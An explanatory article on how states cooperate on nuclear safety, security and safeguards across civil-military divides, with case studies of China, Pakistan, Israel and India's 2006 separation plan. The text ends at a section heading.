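# Bilateral safety cooperation with states whose civilian and military technology institutions are treated differently

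## What is cooperation with only the civilian side of a state?

Bilateral safety cooperation is direct work between two states to prevent accidents with a dangerous technology. Engineers visit each other's plants, regulators compare rules, laboratories test equipment together, and governments promise to warn each other when something goes wrong. When the two states are military rivals, foreign experts often may visit the other country's power stations and universities and work with its regulators and companies, but its weapons laboratories, naval yards and military stocks are closed to them. This arrangement is a civil-military split, and its closed side is the institutions, sites and stocks that the foreign partner may not visit or measure. States have worked across such splits for decades in nuclear technology, and also in biology and spaceflight. The United States and China faced the same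 problem when they opened a dialogue on AI in 2026.

A workshop in Beijing in May 2005 is an example of cooperation with only the civilian side. Specialists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American atomic bombs, demonstrated equipment for guarding and measuring nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research institute. China's own weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, did not take part. Beijing had cut its ties with the American laboratories after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes these events in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Los Alamos staff had toured the academy's sites in 1990 and 1994. A state's military institutions can therefore be closed to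 cooperation because of recent politics, and which institutions are closed can change.

### Safety, security, safeguards and access

Safety means preventing accidents and unintended harm, while security means preventing theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. Safeguards are inspections and accounting, usually by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. A plutonium store needs shelves spaced so that no chain reaction can start (safety), a guarded fence (security), and a foreign inspector to weigh the material (safeguards). The textbook *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) divides nuclear law into these three topics and a fourth, liability for damage.

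How much a state has to reveal depends on whether the cooperation concerns safety, security or safeguards. Two countries can discuss reactor accidents in fairly general terms, because nobody intends an accident. Security is more sensitive, because a guard plan loses its value once outsiders know it. Safeguards require specific information, because their purpose is to check the conduct of the state itself.

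Even definitions can be limited to the civilian side. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton defines nuclear security as covering only material and facilities under civilian control. He acknowledges that other writers include warheads and military stocks, but he leaves them out because his subject is technology with both civilian and military uses, and he considers that a military stock of plutonium no longer has both.

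Access is the right of a partner's experts to enter a site, see equipment or measure material. These are separate permissions. A visitor may walk through a building without seeing the machine that matters, or see the machine without putting an instrument on it. Safety work can get by on very little access, through training courses and published standards. Safeguards cannot, and the reason lies in the method at their centre, material accountancy. Uranium and plutonium do not vanish except inside a reactor, so an inspector can treat a plant like a bank account:

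missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In theory, any shortfall in the nuclear material account means that the state has taken some. In practice, as Acton explains, instruments have errors and inspectors can only sample, so they can reach statistical confidence but never certainty. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year would have to measure it to better than one part in a thousand to detect a loss of 8 kilograms. The accounting also works only inside a boundary. Where a country has a side closed to inspection, inspectors have to watch every point at which material could cross between the two sides, because they cannot check the accounts on the closed side.

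### Where a split comes from

Some states declare for themselves which of their facilities are civilian. India did so in 2006, when its government listed the reactors it would treat as civilian and open to inspection, and kept the others for its own purposes.

In China and Russia, the split between civilian and military work comes from how the institutions developed. The institute in Beijing worked on the Chinese bomb in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Hecker, it had moved to civilian research by the 1970s, while the body that later became the China Academy of Engineering Physics kept the weapons work. Russia's main weapons institutes are in closed cities, although for most of the period one ministry or state corporation has run both the warhead plants and the power stations.

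The outside partner's own law can also restrict cooperation to the civilian side. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s as a private citizen. His hosts, from the normally closed military side, asked for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent a nuclear detonation without authorisation. By Agnew's account, which Hecker repeats, American officials refused because they said the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did not allow it. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from building nuclear weapons.

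Export blacklists work in a similar way. The US Commerce Department has kept the Chinese weapons academy on its Entity List since 1997, so American firms need a licence to supply it. A ban on contacts between agencies can be even less selective. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from bilateral work with China without special clearance, and the ban covers all of China's civil space programme as well as its military one.

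Suppliers sometimes write the line between civilian and military use into the terms of a sale. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts, gives the example of new Chinese reactors that run on Russian fuel. Because the fuel and the technology came from Russia, China is not allowed to use the material these reactors produce for military purposes. This restriction depends on the origin of the fuel and equipment, regardless of which organisation runs the reactor.

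These ways of drawing the line can give different results. The president of the Beijing institute told Hecker in 1994 that it did no defence work, and Hecker says its weapons research ended in 1970. But the institute belongs to the China National Nuclear Corporation, which a 2021 American executive order placed on a list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose securities Americans may not buy.

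People are harder to classify as civilian or military than facilities are. Yang Fujia first visited Los Alamos in 1978 with a delegation of scientists, as a nuclear physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai. He later arranged most of the early contacts between the two weapons laboratories. His work on the Chinese weapons programme, including a nuclear test in 1984, became widely known only through an obituary in 2022. Hecker adds that Chinese universities employed other scientists who worked on both the civilian and military sides.

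The same difficulty arises with American institutions. Los Alamos was a weapons laboratory with a large physics accelerator outside its classified areas, and by the late 1980s Chinese researchers were working at that accelerator. From Beijing's point of view, the American partner was a military institution that did some open research. A rule that sorts institutions by name would have ended the cooperation at the accelerator, while a rule that sorts them by activity would have required someone to check what each visitor did all day. Neither rule is clearly better, since the first is easier to enforce but the second blocks less useful cooperation.

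### Nuclear law has the same split

A state that keeps foreigners out of its military sites is usually not breaking any nuclear treaty, because most of the treaties don't cover those sites. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies to "any land-based civil nuclear power plant", together with the storage and waste facilities on the same site. This definition excludes naval reactors, reactors that make plutonium for weapons, and warhead factories. It also excludes some civilian installations, such as research reactors.

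Within that narrow scope, the convention requires little of its members. Each member reports on what it has done, and the others question it at review meetings held no more than three years apart. The IAEA calls this peer review the convention's main innovation. Article 27 lets each state protect national security information, so a government can meet all its obligations without telling its neighbours about a military reactor a few kilometres from the plant under review.

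The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, deals with security. Its protection rules originally covered only material in peaceful use during international transport. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 110-24* observed that they did not cover nuclear facilities. A 2005 amendment filled much of that gap. According to the text published by the UK government, the convention now covers peaceful material in use, storage and transport, as well as peaceful facilities. The amendment took effect for its first members on 8 May 2016, according to the entry *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

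The amendment extended the convention's civilian coverage but not its military coverage. A later paragraph of its scope article excludes material that a state uses or retains for military purposes and any facility that contains such material, so a single military stock can exclude a whole building from the convention.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states concluded in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, covers more military activity. States must report accidents at "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including reactors on submarines. The duty applies once radioactive material has crossed a border, or may cross one, in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. States may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said that they will. States probably accepted this broader coverage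 because they can warn their neighbours that something has happened, and roughly what is in the air, without giving anyone access to the site.

Lawmakers have also separated civilian from military uses in newer fields. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### What inspectors may look at

The IAEA concludes three main kinds of safeguards agreement, and they differ in how much of a country they open.

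Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. A state may still withdraw material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel. The agreement also starts from what the state declares and does not cover some early steps in the fuel chain. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back and Looking Ahead* notes that Saudi Arabia's comprehensive agreement does not cover its uranium exploration with the China National Nuclear Corporation. States may also adopt an Additional Protocol, which lets the IAEA request access to more locations to look for undeclared material and activities.

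The five recognised nuclear powers have voluntary-offer agreements. Each state offers a list of facilities, the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect, and the state can later remove facilities from the list. The inspections give inspectors experience with advanced plants, and through them the nuclear powers accept a little of the burden they ask other states to carry. Nobody expects the inspections to reveal a secret bomb programme, because these states openly have nuclear weapons.

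India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have item-specific safeguards agreements. These agreements cover a named reactor, a consignment of fuel or a piece of equipment, often because a foreign supplier insisted on it. Inspectors check that the item and whatever it produces stay in peaceful use, but they don't inspect a neighboring reactor that is not covered by an agreement.

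The difference affects what it means to say a country is "under safeguards". Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can at least ask whether the state's declaration is complete. If the agreement is item-specific, the IAEA can accurately report that every inspected item is in order while weapons production goes on elsewhere.

### How much material lies on the closed side

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world's weapon-usable nuclear material at about 1,810 tonnes at the beginning of 2025, with about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of plutonium separated from spent fuel. About 69 per cent of the total is in weapons or available for them, made up of about 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium.

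The share outside civilian programmes is larger, because navies also hold uranium as fuel and some former weapons material has yet to be disposed of. The stocks that IPFM lists as declared civilian, or as the property of states without nuclear weapons, total roughly 340 tonnes, which leaves about four-fifths outside civilian programmes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reached a similar figure in 2016, classing 83 per cent of the material as military.

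Civilian material is not necessarily inspected, either. About 173 tonnes, under a tenth of the total, is subject to international safeguards or monitoring. This figure probably overstates slightly how much is inspected, because it includes about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has a right to monitor but, in IPFM's judgement, probably does not inspect at present. India has 0.4 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards. The inspected stocks that IPFM names add up to the inspected total without any of the 116.8 tonnes of plutonium that the United Kingdom declares as civilian.

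The boundary has also shifted since IPFM's count. IPFM treats 25 tonnes of Russian weapons plutonium as unavailable because Russia promised, in an agreement with the United States, not to use it for military purposes, but Russia formally left that agreement in October 2025. France has said it will reuse material from dismantled warheads in new ones as necessary.

*NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that NTI compared the existing rules to an aviation system that regulated 15 per cent of the planes. Joan Rohlfing of NTI argued that common standards could extend to the military stocks without exposing sensitive information. The comparison describes the rules' coverage well but is a weaker guide to the danger, since armies may well guard warheads more closely than universities guard research reactors. Outsiders have little means of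 checking this. NTI's 2026 index rates 22 countries on how well they protect nuclear material from theft, but it counts only civil sites.

The main cases, all with the United States as the other party, divide as follows.

| Partner and field | Open side | Closed side | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, nuclear | Reactors and plants that India declares civilian | Weapons programme and the reactors left off the list | From 2006 |
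| China, nuclear | China Institute of Atomic Energy; the nuclear regulator | China Academy of Engineering Physics, after some visits up to the 1990s | From 1984 |
| Russia, nuclear | Civilian institutes, naval fuel stores, parts of the weapons laboratories | Warhead assembly plants | 1992–2014 |
| Russia, biology | Former germ-weapons institutes under civilian management | Defence Ministry laboratories | 1990s to early 2010s |
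| China, space | Commercial satellite launches | Ballistic missile programme | 1990s |
| China, AI | Government dialogue and incident channel | Military AI programmes | From 2026 |

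## Why help a rival with safety, and how much is possible without access?

States help their rivals with safety mainly because an accident in one country can harm people in another. On 28 April 1986 a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. The contamination came from Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet government had not warned anyone abroad. Rain deposited radioactive caesium as far away as Wales, where the British government restricted the sale of sheep from some hill farms until 2012.

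Sharing safety information better between plants might have prevented the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. Because of a design flaw, lowering the control rods to shut the reactor down could raise its power for the first few seconds. Engineers had measured this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had corrected the rods before the accident. In May 1989 the operators of Soviet and Western power stations met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members report faults and near-accidents to each other and send teams to watch and criticise how staff work at each other's plants. The operators also had a commercial motive, because an accident at any plant can turn the public against all of them.

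The association deals only with power stations, so Soviet and Western engineers could compare control rooms while their governments still aimed missiles at each other. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much safer this has made the plants, because members keep the reviews confidential and probably would not speak frankly otherwise.

Theft is also a danger to other countries, because thieves can carry stolen plutonium across a border and use it there. A government therefore has a selfish reason to help a rival guard its material. Put crudely, the help is worth giving when:

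fall in the chance of a disaster × harm the disaster would do to the donor > cost of the help + military gain to the rival

Helping a rival make a power station safer usually gives it little military advantage, and the donor's engineers can visit the plant to see whether the help is working. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. A stolen or accidentally detonated weapon could do enormous harm, but help in preventing this might also give the rival a military advantage, and a donor that cannot see the weapons does not know whether it has made a disaster less likely.

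### How permissive action links work

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, began with a tour of NATO airfields at the end of the 1950s. Harold Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, described the tour in an interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. He saw allied aircraft on five-minute alert with American bombs already attached, guarded by a single American soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out to their aircraft, and decided the arrangement was ridiculous.

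Agnew proposed an electronic lock inside the bomb. Don Cotter, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, had colleagues build a prototype, which he and Agnew demonstrated to a congressional committee. When the wrong lights came on, they changed their commentary to match and did not mention the fault. They won the committee's support.

The lock interrupts the electrical path that arms the weapon, and only the right code closes that path. A thief who needed ten seconds for each attempt could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours, so later American locks used longer codes and stopped working after a few wrong attempts. A thief could also cut a lock off the outside of a bomb or wire around it, so engineers put the lock deep inside, where bypassing it would require taking the weapon apart.

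The idea of putting a lock inside a weapon and keeping the code somewhere else is simple enough to explain in a speech. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them. Soviet engineers could then build locks for their own warheads without showing the warheads to anyone.

Supplying the device is much harder. The donor's engineers would have to know how the rival's firing circuits work, which is among a weapons laboratory's most closely guarded secrets. They would also reveal how their own lock works and perhaps how to defeat it. The recipient would have to trust that the supplier had not built in a hidden way to keep the weapon locked.

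### China's request for the locks

Agnew first travelled to China in about 1980. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he visited the nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982, when he was running General Atomics, a private company. His hosts there asked for the locks. Agnew thought the United States should agree, and he pointed out that the technology was not classified.

The reason for the American refusal is less certain than Hecker's account suggests. In his interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew links the Non-Proliferation Treaty argument to India and Pakistan. He raised their case in July 2005 with Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, and Brooks replied that Department of Energy lawyers had ruled it out. Agnew gives no legal reason for refusing China.

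The treaty argument also fits India and Pakistan better than China. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts a state as a nuclear power only if it tested a weapon before 1967. China qualifies because it tested one in 1964. India and Pakistan tested theirs later, so under the treaty they are still non-nuclear-weapon states, even though they have nuclear weapons. Agnew objected that neither country had signed the treaty, but the United States had, and the duty falls on the supplier. His better argument was that a lock does not help a state acquire a weapon it already has.

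The refusal does not seem to have kept the technology from China for long. In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos suggested that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. They inferred this from conversations and had no confirmation.

### Why some safety technology is harder to share

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why a nuclear power shares safety and security technology with some states and withholds it from others.

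The usual explanations for refusing to help a rival with nuclear safety are that leaders fear the political cost of being seen to help an enemy, or fear that the help will spread nuclear weapons or improve them. Ding accepts that both fears matter, but argues that they do not explain every refusal, because governments have sometimes shared technology in spite of them. His own explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. Engineers can convey a simple device by describing its general principle, but a complex one also requires tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully write down. Engineers pass it on by working together regularly, and they need enough trust to discuss particular designs and failures. If the technology is complex and the engineers rarely meet, a transfer is likely to fail even when leaders on both sides see the benefit.

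Agnew's trips to China provide a small example of what documents leave out. Chinese scientists had carefully read an American bulletin that described workers in Nevada lowering bombs on a "skinny steel tower". They thought skinny steel was a special alloy and asked Agnew for its formula, and he cleared up the mistake in a minute's conversation.

Ding compares cases in which the United States was the possible donor:

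- In the early 1960s it passed the idea of permissive action links to the Soviet Union, at a time when the two countries came close to war over Cuba. The early locks were fairly simple, and the general idea was enough. This case suggests that hostility alone does not prevent sharing.
- In the 1990s it gave Russia more complicated help, after scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun to work together regularly. Here the contact between engineers made the difference, on Ding's account.
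- It did not transfer the locks to China in the 1990s or to Pakistan in the early 2000s. By then the technology was more complex, and the engineers had much weaker ties than the Americans had with the Russians.

The comparison is persuasive about what complex help requires, but less so about why governments refuse it. Engineers lacked regular contact on weapons safety partly because their governments had decided against it. Weapons scientists from China and the United States visited each other's laboratories between 1988 and 1994, and Hecker reports that his Chinese hosts were particularly interested in the safety and security of weapons. The State Department then limited the first joint work to nonproliferation and safeguards. Much of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage, and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Those political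 fears are the explanation that Ding wants to supplement.

According to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, a committee of leading American and Pakistani scientists met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure command-and-control codes for its nuclear arsenal. The details remain classified. If the committee passed on useful knowledge about codes, Pakistan gained part of what a permissive action link provides, even if it never received an American lock.

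There are very few cases, and they differ in several ways at once. Russia in the 1990s had close scientific ties with the United States, but it also had a friendly government and urgently needed money. The safest reading is therefore that complex help requires regular contact, though regular contact may not be enough. The possible Russian help to China would fit this reading, since Hecker saw several signs of close cooperation between the two countries' weapons institutes in the 1990s.

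### Pakistan received help without opening its sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government feared that extremists might seize Pakistani nuclear weapons and began a secret programme to help guard them. Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from a single *New York Times* article published in November 2007. The newspaper had obtained the information three years earlier and held it back at the White House's request, according to Agence France-Presse.

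The article put the spending at almost $100 million over six years. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives a figure of more than $100 million appropriated between 2001 and 2007, and describes the effort as an attempt to repeat the American programme that had secured weapons and material in the former Soviet Union. The money paid for Pakistani staff to train in the United States and for equipment ranging from helicopters to night-vision devices. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that the United States was also paying for a training centre in Pakistan, which was due to open in 2007 but was still unfinished. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* cites a separate *Washington Post* account of intrusion detectors and identification systems.

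Pakistan did not let American experts into its nuclear sites, since a visitor who learned where the weapons were and how the guards protected them would know much of what a raid would require. Agnew's visit to Lop Nur shows that such visits can yield intelligence. Afterwards, American officials showed him satellite pictures and asked him to identify the buildings. He could not, because he had paid attention to the technical work and not to the layout. But he had asked the people he met to write their names and universities in his notebook, and he said that this list was very useful to Americans who monitored the Chinese programme.

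Without access, the Americans could count the detectors they shipped and the guards they trained, and visit the unfinished training centre. They could not check whether the Pakistanis had installed the detectors where the weapons were and maintained them, or whether a trained guard was still in the job a year later. They also could not judge the danger from a disloyal officer. A former official who had worked on the programme told *The New York Times* (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that "you are never sure what you really accomplished." Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) quotes the *Times* article on the debate that followed over whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details had undercut the effort.

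Help of this kind can still be worth giving. If a stolen Pakistani bomb would do $1 trillion of harm to the United States, a $100 million programme would pay for itself by cutting the chance of such a theft by one in ten thousand. Even with full access, the donor could not distinguish a change that small from no change, so the calculation supports cheap help in general better than it supports any particular programme. Access would mainly have shown the Americans obvious failures, such as detectors still in their boxes.

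Another objection, made in a Foreign Policy In Focus article, is that the United States has little to teach Pakistan because it has a poor record of securing its own weapons, material and secrets. The complaint about American competence is fair, but it is a weak reason to doubt the value of American help. An intrusion detector works the same way whoever supplies it, and a laboratory that has had security failures may know more about them than one that has not looked for any.

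### Safer weapons may be kept at higher readiness

Some of the help might also change how the recipient handles its weapons. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may spread the weapons out or keep them ready to fire, instead of leaving them in a guarded store. The locks would then reduce the danger from each weapon but increase the number of weapons in dangerous places.

Agnew's interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project offers some support for this objection. Most of the American military opposed permissive action links at first. Officers took the locks as a sign of distrust and worried that the codes might not reach them in a war. But John D. Stevenson, an Air Force major general, welcomed the locks because they let him disperse his weapons. Without them, he said, he had to keep the weapons under guard and lost flexibility.

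The same interview also suggests a reply, since the NATO aircraft that alarmed Agnew were already on five-minute alert, with one soldier guarding them, before the locks existed. The governments had chosen that readiness because they feared a Soviet attack, and the lock made an existing practice less dangerous. Dispersal can also reduce risk. A force spread over many sites is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so its commanders have less reason to fire early.

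The strength of the objection depends on how the recipient already keeps its weapons. If a state already keeps armed aircraft or missiles on alert, locks are unlikely to make matters much worse. If it stores its warheads apart from its missiles, a thief has to seize both and put them together, which is a crude but strong protection. That state might give up this protection once it has locks. A donor without access would have trouble noticing the change, and one general's remark is weak evidence of how often it happens.

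The donor can also choose help that gives a government less reason to move its weapons out of central storage. Fences, detectors and better-trained guards do this by making the store safer. Much of the equipment the United States is known to have provided to Pakistan was of this kind.

### Israel receives safety information on the civilian side

The American relationship with Israel carries less of this risk because it is limited to civilian safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power stations, has arrangements to exchange technical information about nuclear safety with the Israel Atomic Energy Commission. The Israeli commission runs research centres at Soreq and Dimona. IAEA inspectors visit the small reactor at Soreq, which the United States supplied, but not the larger one at Dimona, which most outside experts believe produced the plutonium for Israel's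 undeclared nuclear weapons.

The American regulator's information can be useful at Dimona even if its staff never enter the site. The reactor has run since the 1960s, and Israeli engineers can apply published work on ageing metal or earthquake damage to it themselves, just as they could to a civilian plant. The Americans do not learn the result, much as in Pakistan, but they avoid supplying equipment to a weapons programme.

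They would not necessarily have learned more from visits, because a donor learns little from a site visit if the host decides what visitors see. American scientists toured Dimona several times in the 1960s, on terms that Israel controlled, and did not find the underground plutonium separation plant.

### How much access each form of help needs

The main forms of help can be ranked by how much the recipient has to reveal, starting with the least.

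| Form of help | What the recipient has to reveal | What the donor can learn about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards and ideas | Nothing | Only what the recipient chooses to report |
| Training | The people it sends and the questions they ask | Whether they understood the course |
| Equipment | Roughly what the equipment has to protect | What arrived, and where the recipient says it went |
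| Joint work on site | The site, and often the equipment or material | Whether the protection works during the visit |

Published knowledge spreads with little effort from the donor. When Agnew heard that a Chinese parachute test had failed, he mailed an American handbook on parachutes to a Chinese weapons designer he knew. The designer replied that it was last year's edition and that they already had the new one. A state can also borrow a procedure and apply it in private. For example, NTI has campaigned for nuclear-armed states to commission independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of their own weapons, which a government could do without admitting foreigners.

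Training reveals a little more in both directions. Agnew said he learned a lot from the questions his Chinese hosts asked, and they presumably learned something from the ones he declined to answer. But training can take place at a site that contains no secrets, which makes it easier to continue when relations are bad. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, yet NTI (2026) describes a meeting of Chinese and American experts at the centre in July 2026.

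Equipment is harder to rank because the access it needs depends on how closely it has to fit what it protects. A night-vision device works at any fence, so the donor can deliver it without learning anything about the site. A radiation detector at a gate needs some adjustment for the material that might pass through. A permissive action link has to fit the inside of a particular warhead, so the donor could hardly supply one without learning how the weapon works.

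Joint work on site gives engineers the regular contact that Ding considers necessary for complex technology. It also lets the donor see whether the equipment is in use. American and Russian laboratories worked this way at some sites from the 1990s, though some buildings at those sites stayed closed.

Even site access is not enough to make the warhead itself safer. American designers require a weapon to be "one-point safe", meaning it must produce no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also use insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to detonate in a fire or a fall. The 1994 Los Alamos paper concluded that China apparently had neither feature and relied on careful handling instead. An outsider could help add them only by working on the design. Chinese scientists told Hecker that year that they wanted a few more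 nuclear tests to improve safety, and China said that a July 1996 test had demonstrated insensitive explosives. But according to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, an October 1994 test proved the principles of a more advanced warhead, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile.

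## How did India split its nuclear programme in two?

India had to divide its nuclear programme deliberately, because the Department of Atomic Energy ran all of it and had built both the power stations and the bombs. The department's main laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) near Mumbai, worked on reactor safety as well as weapons, and the same people, fuel and sites could serve either purpose. In the first version of its separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006), the government described the weapons programme as an offshoot of power research, "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme".

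Foreign suppliers had learned about this overlap in 1974, when India set off its first nuclear explosion using plutonium made in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common rules for nuclear sales. From 1992 those rules barred sales of reactors and fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. After India tested weapons again in May 1998, the United States restricted more than 200 Indian organisations, according to a Reuters report cited by Power Technology. India could build its own reactors by then, but it had little uranium and almost nobody would sell it more.

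### The bargain of 2005 to 2008

On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and would press other suppliers to change their rules. Singh would separate India's civilian facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and place them under safeguards. According to the separation plan, both governments had agreed that the aim was not to limit India's weapons.

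India presented the plan in March 2006, during Bush's visit to New Delhi, and named the individual reactors in May. In December Congress passed the Hyde Act, which exempted India from the American ban. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. On 6 September the suppliers waived their rule by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. In October the two governments signed a trade agreement, known as the "123 agreement" after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires one.

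*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell India nuclear goods for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, even though other Indian facilities stay closed to inspection. Members must report approved sales to each other, and the usual extra restraint still applies to technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The text lists India's side of the bargain, including its moratorium on nuclear tests, only as voluntary steps that the group has noted.

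Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not specify what would follow another Indian test. A member that thinks circumstances have changed can call for consultations, but the group would then have to agree on a response. American law is stricter, because the Hyde Act ends the exemption if India tests. India could therefore lose American fuel after a test and still buy from another supplier willing to continue sales.

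The 123 agreement adds conditions for whatever the United States supplies. India may reprocess American-origin spent fuel (dissolve it to extract the plutonium), but only in new plants built for safeguarded material. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), the American consent covers two such plants, and spent fuel had by then been accumulating at the American-built Tarapur power station for nearly 40 years. Either government can end the 123 agreement with a year's notice, and the United States may then ask for its equipment and material back.

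### How India chose its civilian facilities

India decided for itself which facilities were civilian. Its main criterion was whether inspections would harm national security. A facility also stayed off the civilian list if it stood in a larger complex of military importance, even if it did no military work itself. The government declared a reactor's connection to the public grid irrelevant, so some ordinary power stations are not on the civilian list.

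| Facility | What India decided in 2006 |
|---|---|
| 14 power reactors | Open to IAEA inspectors in stages from 2006 to 2014 |
| 8 power reactors | Closed |
| 2 fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam | Closed |
| Future power reactors and breeders | Open if India classes them as civilian |
| CIRUS research reactor | Permanent shutdown in 2010 |
| French fuel from the Apsara research reactor | Move it out of BARC, then open it to inspectors |
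| Tarapur reprocessing plant | Open only during agreed processing runs |
| 3 heavy-water plants | Civilian, but without inspections |
| 9 research institutes, including a cancer centre | Civilian, with nothing for inspectors to check |

India's decisions on the two research reactors, CIRUS and Apsara, kept inspectors out of BARC. It chose to shut down CIRUS rather than open it to inspection, and it offered to move Apsara's foreign fuel out of BARC to be inspected.

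The government calculated that the share of its power-reactor capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 per cent, which makes the concession look larger than it was. *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2007) includes four reactors that inspectors already visited, because the United States and Canada had supplied them on that condition, and two 1,000-megawatt reactors that Russia was building at Kudankulam, which would have come under safeguards anyway. The bargain added eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each, or 1,760 megawatts in all, which is less than the capacity of the two Russian units.

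Indian ministers later told parliament that the split had gone as planned. Fourteen reactors, with a capacity of 4,380 megawatts, were under safeguards and could use imported uranium, while eight, with 2,400 megawatts, ran on Indian uranium. India had a reason to put reactors under safeguards because it had been short of fuel and each safeguarded reactor could use imports. Critics say that imported fuel frees Indian uranium for weapons.

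### Why the breeders stayed outside

A fast breeder runs on plutonium and produces more of it than it uses. Neutrons escaping from the core strike a surrounding layer of uranium, the blanket, and turn some of it into new plutonium. India wants breeders because it has little uranium but around 500,000 tonnes of thorium, a metal that a reactor can convert into fuel. *Why Kalpakkam's criticality is India's big nuclear moment* (Purkayastha, 2026) describes three stages, in which heavy-water reactors burn uranium and leave plutonium behind, breeders use that plutonium to produce more fuel, and a third generation of reactors will run on thorium.

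The separation plan justifies keeping the breeders closed on the grounds that the technology was still at the research stage. Frontline's *Hurdles ahead* also cites the protection of Indian know-how and the breeder's strategic importance. Anil Kakodkar, who then headed the Department of Atomic Energy, told the *Indian Express* in February 2006 that the breeders could not go on the civilian list because India needed them for both energy and its nuclear deterrent.

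The military interest comes from the blanket, which produces very pure plutonium that is well suited to weapons. In 2007 the physicists Alexander Glaser and M. V. Ramana estimated that the 500-megawatt prototype at Kalpakkam could make about 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 17 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms each. This estimate of capacity does not show that India plans to use the reactor that way. Indian engineers also want the plutonium to start further breeders.

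India probably also had to keep some ordinary reactors closed to inspectors so that they could fuel the breeder without opening it to inspection. Under the safeguards agreement, inspections cover plutonium from a listed reactor wherever it goes, and any plant that uses the plutonium comes under safeguards for as long as it does so. If India fuelled the breeder with plutonium from one of the 14 open reactors, inspectors would gain access to the breeder.

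The argument that the breeder was immature has proved fairly accurate. Down To Earth's *One step closer* reports that construction began in 2004 with a target of 2010, and the prototype first sustained a chain reaction on 6 April 2026. Ramana told the magazine that the delay showed how complicated such reactors are. Once the design works, immaturity will no longer justify the exclusion, but the deterrent could still do so indefinitely.

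### What "safeguards in perpetuity" means

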